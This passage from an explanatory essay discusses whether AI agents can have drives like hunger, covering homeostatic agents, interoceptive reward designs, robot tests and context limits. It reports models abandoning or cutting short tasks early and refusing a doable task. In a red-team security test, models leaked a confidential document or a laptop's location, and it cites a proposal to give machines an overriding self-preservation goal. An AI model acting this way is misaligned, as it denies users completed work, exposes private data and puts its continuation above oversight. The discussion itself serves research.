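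Researchers could also tie the strength of a steering direction to the energy variable, so that the model's calculations change as its energy falls. But the pain experiments are a reason for caution, because steering made some models choose harmful actions without making them seek relief.

Animals also learn from what happens to their bodies. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In a simulation, an agent learned the same response because acting early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

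A language model with frozen weights doesn't learn in this way, but a stored note that lunch helped the user can still affect what it does later. More text therefore restores part of what is missing. Training the model on the drive variable could restore more, because each fall in the drive would change the weights and make the action that reduced it more likely next time.

The learning can happen before the body has recovered. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet the total amount of water delivered by either route determined when they stopped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste provides an early estimate of how much the water will reduce thirst, and that the brain bases the reward on this estimate. Their proposal also helps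 answer Matthen's objection that restored balance comes too late to explain why food itself is rewarding.

A model can ignore "your hunger is 9 out of 10" without consequence unless the software imposes one. More text or a better sensor can indicate a consequence but can't create it. Designers have to make the agent's abilities depend on its hunger level, as Hansen and colleagues did with energy by stopping agents that ran out. Even then, a model whose weights are fixed won't learn from the experience unless someone records it or trains the model on it.

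No method is known to give a model the felt urge that a sentence about hunger leaves out. More text leaves the model in the position of Mary, the scientist in the thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen it. A sensor supplies more data, and training could produce an agent that acts as if it were hungry. Some theories imply that an agent that regulated its own internal state in the right way would have feelings, but there is no accepted test for whether it does.

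### What words keep and add

A description of hunger can explain its cause as well as report it. Hunger may feel much the same whether someone has missed lunch or started a tablet that increases appetite. If a user writes "these tablets make me hungry all the time", the agent learns that the hunger may not reflect a need for food.

Words also record past events, such as the first lunch that the men with severe amnesia had forgotten. Numbers can be more exact than feelings. A food diary can show that someone ate 1,100 calories yesterday, which nobody could tell from a hunger pang.

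Unlike a drive, which regulates only the body it belongs to, a sentence can describe someone else's body. A woman might write that her father insists he isn't hungry but has lost weight since his wife died. Her message contains his account, her doubts about it and a possible cause. Hungry people can also tell people who have just eaten how strong the urge to eat is, which is hard to judge after a meal because of the hot-cold empathy gap.

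### The user who has not eaten

A user may tell an agent that they haven't eaten since yesterday and have a meeting until three, without saying how hungry they are. The message may also be out of date by half past two if someone has passed round sandwiches. The agent can address both problems by asking whether the user wants food sent in at the break. It can also put a reminder in its notes so that it doesn't lose track of lunch as later messages arrive.

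A live glucose reading would be more useful than a longer description of hunger if the user takes insulin, but if the user mentions surgery at four, those words matter more than any reading. The formula gives a 20-unit meal a value of 82.5 whether or not the user has to fast, so an agent that followed only the formula would order lunch even when the user must fast.

The missing effects on value, learning and survival matter less here because the hunger is the user's. The user's body already makes food more rewarding, and an instruction can give the agent a reason to help. The agent's own hunger might interfere with helping. If a designer made the user's hunger one of the quantities in the agent's drive, a shortage of the agent's own energy would make it value feeding the user less, just as thirst reduces the value of a meal.

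### Agents that regulate a variable

Researchers have built and tested agents whose internal variables do more than appear in a prompt. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while regulating its own learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network either "ingested" the current digit or rejected it. It chose by testing both learning rates on recent images and keeping the one that gave better accuracy.

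The researchers then kept swapping the labels, so images of zeros might count as nines. Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve.

The result shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its learning rate when the rules keep changing. It is weaker evidence for Man and colleagues' broader idea that being vulnerable to its own mistakes makes a network more adaptable. They didn't compare their method with standard ones that adjust learning rates automatically. They liken the digits to cups of coffee and beer that the network must tell apart. But in their published pseudocode, the network's own label determines which way the learning rate moves, even if the label is wrong.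 Someone who drinks beer thinking it is coffee still gets drowsy, whereas this network would get the effect of coffee.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses regulated variables to study helping. In its simplest simulation, one agent controls the food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent has high or low energy, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at every step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

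An agent trained only to regulate its own energy rarely passed the food, even when it could observe its partner's energy. Yoshida and Man then redefined its drive as

*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

The drive is about 3.0 when energy is low and about 0.05 when it is high, so feeding a hungry partner now earned the agent about half as much as feeding itself when hungry. Agents with this coupled drive kept both their own and their partner's energy up. Those that could not see their partner's energy passed food often, in case it was needed, while those that could see it learned to pass food when it was low.

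Passing the food could never improve the uncoupled agent's own energy, so refusing was its best strategy. The result therefore doesn't show that only a shared drive could give an agent a reason to help.

Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to infer a partner's energy from its outward expressions. Each agent learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then applied that knowledge to its partner. This worked because both agents produced expressions in the same way. A language model has no expressions of hunger of its own, so it has to learn the relationship from people's descriptions.

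In a more complex version, the agents moved around a field. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it, and the run ended if either agent's energy fell below −1. Low energy therefore made it harder to get more energy, as it does for a weak animal. This is closer to a bodily need than a warning in a prompt is, but the agents were small networks trained in simulation, not language models.

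### Proposals for larger systems

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed giving machines an overriding goal of self-preservation. They drew on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials that can sense damage and sometimes repair themselves. They suggested that such machines might have equivalents to feeling, which would motivate them and help them evaluate their actions. The paper does not describe a working machine.

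In *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023), Lee, Oh and colleagues set out a more general design that separates an agent's internal variables from the outside world, keeps those variables fairly stable, and makes them the main source of reward. The variables needn't belong to a biological body. The design builds on W. Ross Ashby's work on "essential variables", which a system must keep within limits to survive. Lee and colleagues also describe existing robots with artificial hormones, including one that tolerates larger energy deficits when energy is plentiful, but they offer their own design as a framework for others to develop.

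Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes variables that influence an agent's actions from passive telemetry, such as a temperature reading that the system records but never uses. In his proposal, an agent's reward is

*r* = *r*(task) − *λc*,

where *c* measures how far its internal variables have strayed from their safe ranges and *λ* sets how much that matters. The same variables can also make the agent more cautious or more willing to explore.

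Candia-Rivera suggests that this could stop success at a task from compensating for internal damage, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering lunch and overheating carries a penalty of 6. When *λ* is 1, the robot still gains 4 points, so the delivery is worthwhile. When *λ* is 2, it loses 2 points and should stop. Unless the penalty grows without limit, a sufficiently valuable task can still outweigh it.

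Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, raise a problem with adding such variables to a language model. Animals learn to regulate their bodies and act in the world first, and humans then attach language to what they have learned. Developers often train a model on language first and add vision and action later. A language model that acquired an energy variable late in training might therefore learn to regulate it by reasoning about what people do when they are hungry. It is not yet known whether the order makes a lasting difference. As of 2025, Kadambi and colleagues knew of no multimodal language model with internal embodiment in the biological sense.

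### Only another number

A sceptic can object that a variable in software is only another number, whatever its designer calls it. Man and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier work, in which researchers had systems keep arbitrary values within a range and called those values "homeostatic", though nothing in the systems' operation depended on them.

Candia-Rivera replies that a variable is interoceptive because of what it does, regardless of where it comes from. It has to reflect whether the system can keep operating, influence which actions the system chooses, and help regulate the system over short and long periods. Blood sugar can also be written as a number, and it matters to an animal because so much else depends on it. This is a good reply to the claim that no software variable could work like a drive, but it doesn't argue that the variable would produce a feeling. Candia-Rivera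 says explicitly that his framework doesn't imply subjective experience.

The objection is stronger when it concerns stakes. If a program stops an agent at zero energy, changing the stored value from 0 to 100 removes the agent's need. Writing a better number on a starving patient's chart does nothing for the patient. A battery-powered robot is closer to the patient in this respect, because changing the number on its gauge doesn't charge the battery.

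## Deployed systems: power levels, token limits and claims to have a body

Some robots now use a language model to decide what to do and when to recharge. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested such a robot in the office of the authors' company, Andon Labs. The robot had wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. At each step the model chose one action, such as driving, taking a photo or returning to the charging dock. It could also request the battery level, which it received as text.

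### Passing the butter

The scored tasks were based on somebody in the office wanting butter. The robot had to find a delivery, work out which package held the butter, take it to the person and wait while they picked it up. Each model attempted each of the six tasks five times. For comparison, three people steered the same robot from a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the office in advance.

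| | Average over six tasks | Noticed that the user had moved | Waited for the user to take the butter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 67% |

In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for the dock six seconds later. The user had asked it to deliver the butter and then go back to charge, so it followed the literal request but probably left with the butter still on its tray. If asked in writing whether a person who orders butter wants to take it off the tray, Grok 4 would very likely have said yes. An agent that knows what people want may not use that knowledge while it is navigating and controlling a robot. The messaging system was also awkward, since even people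 failed to wait before leaving in a third of their attempts.

Descriptions of the robot's body affected what the models did. During testing, a model drove the robot down the stairs. It began to avoid stairs after the team told it that it was a wheeled robot. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people could put things on its tray.

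### The failing charger

The robot had enough charge for all the scored tasks. Earlier in development, its battery was running low when the dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot, and the software kept sending it the same instruction to redock. At first, the model reported a battery level of 19 per cent and a docking timeout, and recommended that a person check the dock. By about the twentieth attempt, it was producing pages of mock error messages. It also wrote a therapist's notes on its "Docking anxiety, separation from charger" and a musical to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

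The log suggests that this apparent panic about a dying battery came from the text in the model's input. The battery level, voltage and current in the musical are the same as in the model's second, sober reply, so a falling reading can't explain the change in tone. By the time of the musical, the input held more than twenty copies of one instruction, a long series of failures, and the model's own increasingly theatrical replies. A system that continues text will tend to continue a joke, and much of this text is parody, including a line from the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

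The low battery may still have influenced the tone. To find out, Sharrock and colleagues would have had to repeat the run with a full battery, or with a recurring failure unrelated to power. They could not recreate the meltdown in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge.

The incident gave the team an idea for a security test. They let the battery run low, made the charger seem broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have recognized that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share pictures but revealed where the laptop was when a user offered to come and close it. Either model might have done the same with a full battery, so the test doesn't show that a need for power influenced their behavior. The simulated worlds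 with limited energy provide better evidence of that influence because researchers could vary the energy and the instructions separately.

### Running out of room to write

Language models also have a limit unrelated to batteries, the context window, which is all the text a model can use at once, including the answer it is writing. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other Claude models receive the size of the window at the start of each request. After every tool call, they receive an update, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. The update is a state description, and the limit it describes is real, because the model stops writing when it reaches the end of the window.

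Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the model behaved in Devin, the company's coding agent. As its context window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes sooner. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished because it estimated it was nearly out of room, even when plenty remained. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave its wrong estimates very precisely. An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop the behaviour, so Cognition added a reminder at the end.

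Another remedy worked better. Cognition switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but had its software stop the agent at 200,000 tokens. An agent that had used 150,000 tokens would therefore appear to have 850,000 left, when it actually had 50,000. With this setup, the model worked normally.

The agent's behaviour therefore seems to have depended on its estimate of the room it had left, not on when the software would stop it. Cognition published no figures for this comparison, and a report from one company can't show why the estimate mattered. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing before its window ran out, or the model may have been imitating people who are short of time. It may also have reasoned that an unfinished program is useless, which would make an early finish sensible without any urge to stop. Anthropic gave developers similar advice in its 2025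 prompting guide. It warned that Claude might try to wrap up near the limit, and suggested telling the model that the software would shorten the conversation automatically, so it had no need to stop early.

Models can also abandon a task as too long when they receive no running count of tokens. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The hardest version, with 12 disks, takes at least 4,095 moves. The researchers judged that every puzzle fitted well within the models' limits, but 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66 per cent of DeepSeek R1's and 11 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's came from abandoning the puzzle as too long. Anthropic does not send Sonnet 3.7 a token count, so something else,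 such as its training, must have led it to give up over length.

Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model how many tokens its answer had taken, and calculated

*T* = estimated tokens / actual tokens.

Models that complained about length overestimated the work by about 24 per cent, and the others underestimated it by about 19 per cent. The researchers conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimate after the model had answered, so a model that had just called the task too long may have given an estimate consistent with that. Their training result is more informative. Fine-tuning a model on successful solutions without such complaints cut the behaviour by more than half, although the model's actual limits had not changed.

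### Whether later models still stop early

Anthropic's engineers saw much less of this behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5, they had needed to clear the context window from time to time and start a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was "gone" in Opus 4.5, but an Anthropic engineer who worked on the same kind of software says only that the model "largely removed" it. Several later models, including Claude Opus 5.5, no longer receive the automatic count.

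They can still respond to a warning from other software. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a live usage indicator, a warning near the limit, and a command for replacing old parts of the conversation with a summary. After the first warning, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly finished and gave an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly made room by summarising. These models really were close to a hard limit, so finishing at that point is not the fault that Cognition described.

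Some of the models did summarise too early without a one-sentence instruction from Devoto and colleagues to consider it only once the window was 85 per cent full. Without that instruction, and with a window of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first summarised at 29 per cent and Opus 5.5 at 16 per cent. With windows of that size or larger, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about 8 points lower than when the software decided when to summarise. Kimi K3's developers had penalised overlong work in training, which may have taught it to save tokens unnecessarily. Early stopping has faded in Anthropic's own tests, but recent models can still start saving tokens too soon when they aren't told when to summarise.

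### How far this resembles fatigue

Tired people and Sonnet 4.5 both cut back before they reach a real limit. They also recover in roughly similar ways. Short breaks relieve only part of a person's fatigue. The engineer at Anthropic found that a fresh start was enough for Sonnet 4.5, but summarising the earlier conversation was not.

People get tired without being told how long they have worked, whereas Sonnet 4.5's haste depended on its estimate of how much room it had left. Cognition removed that haste by enlarging the context window beyond what the agent would use. Long conversations have another effect that is more like tiredness. According to Anthropic, models become less accurate and recall less as the text grows. This decline doesn't depend on the model's estimate of how full its window is, so a larger stated limit would not be expected to reverse it.

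Researchers measure people's fatigue by asking how they feel, but a model's reports about its own state are unreliable. "Anxiety" about token limits is a nickname for a model's stopping or economising early. Sofroniew and colleagues found a desperation pattern in Sonnet 4.5 as it noted its token use. This suggests that the model represents the situation as urgent, but not that it feels anything about it.

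### Chatbots that speak of desire

Companion chatbots often write as if they had bodies, and some users respond as they would to a partner. *Does AI Get Horny?* (Horgan, 2026) retells a case from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*. A woman called Aryin fell in love with a chatbot named Leo, which was good at talking about sex, and spent up to 50 hours a week chatting with it. She left it when it began to fawn over her. Leo's words evidently mattered to her, but the case doesn't show whether they described anything in Leo.

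Horgan argues that they described nothing, because lust involves hormones and genitals and a chatbot has neither. He adds that giving it a robot face that reddens would not make it really blush or feel ashamed. He extends the argument to every feeling and concludes that AI systems do not desire at all. Like Li and Etchemendy's argument about hunger, his is persuasive for lust, where the missing organs are part of what the word describes, but less so for wanting in general, since the action theory of desire requires no organs.

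He also bets that Aryin, even while declaring her love, would have admitted that Leo felt nothing. That is a guess about one person, but *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) offers a hypothesis about why people might react this way. Throughout human evolution, only living creatures that could be hurt and had to keep themselves alive could hold a fluent, responsive conversation, so human brains came to treat such conversation as a sign of an agent with intentions. Language models produce that sign without a living body, and the brain responds to it even in users who know what the system is.

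Macrine's article is theoretical, and the hypothesis needs testing. The hypothesis predicts that people's responses will depend on how a system communicates, not on what they believe about it. It concerns agency, intention and understanding, so the idea that people will also attribute needs to a fluent chatbot is an extension of it. Researchers could test both ideas by having a chatbot mention that it is tired, varying how fluently it writes, and first explaining to half the users that it has no body. If the hypothesis extends to needs, users of the fluent version should be more likely to let it rest, and the explanation should make little difference.

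Users might also be playing along, as people do when they say that a car is thirsty. Paying users for each minute they keep the chatbot working would help to show whether they are, because someone who is only playing along has little reason to give up money to be kind to it. Macrine expects interface changes to correct people's impressions better than user education would. If that is right, a lunch-ordering agent that writes "I'm starving too" would mislead people even with a disclaimer underneath, and its developers would do better to remove the sentence.
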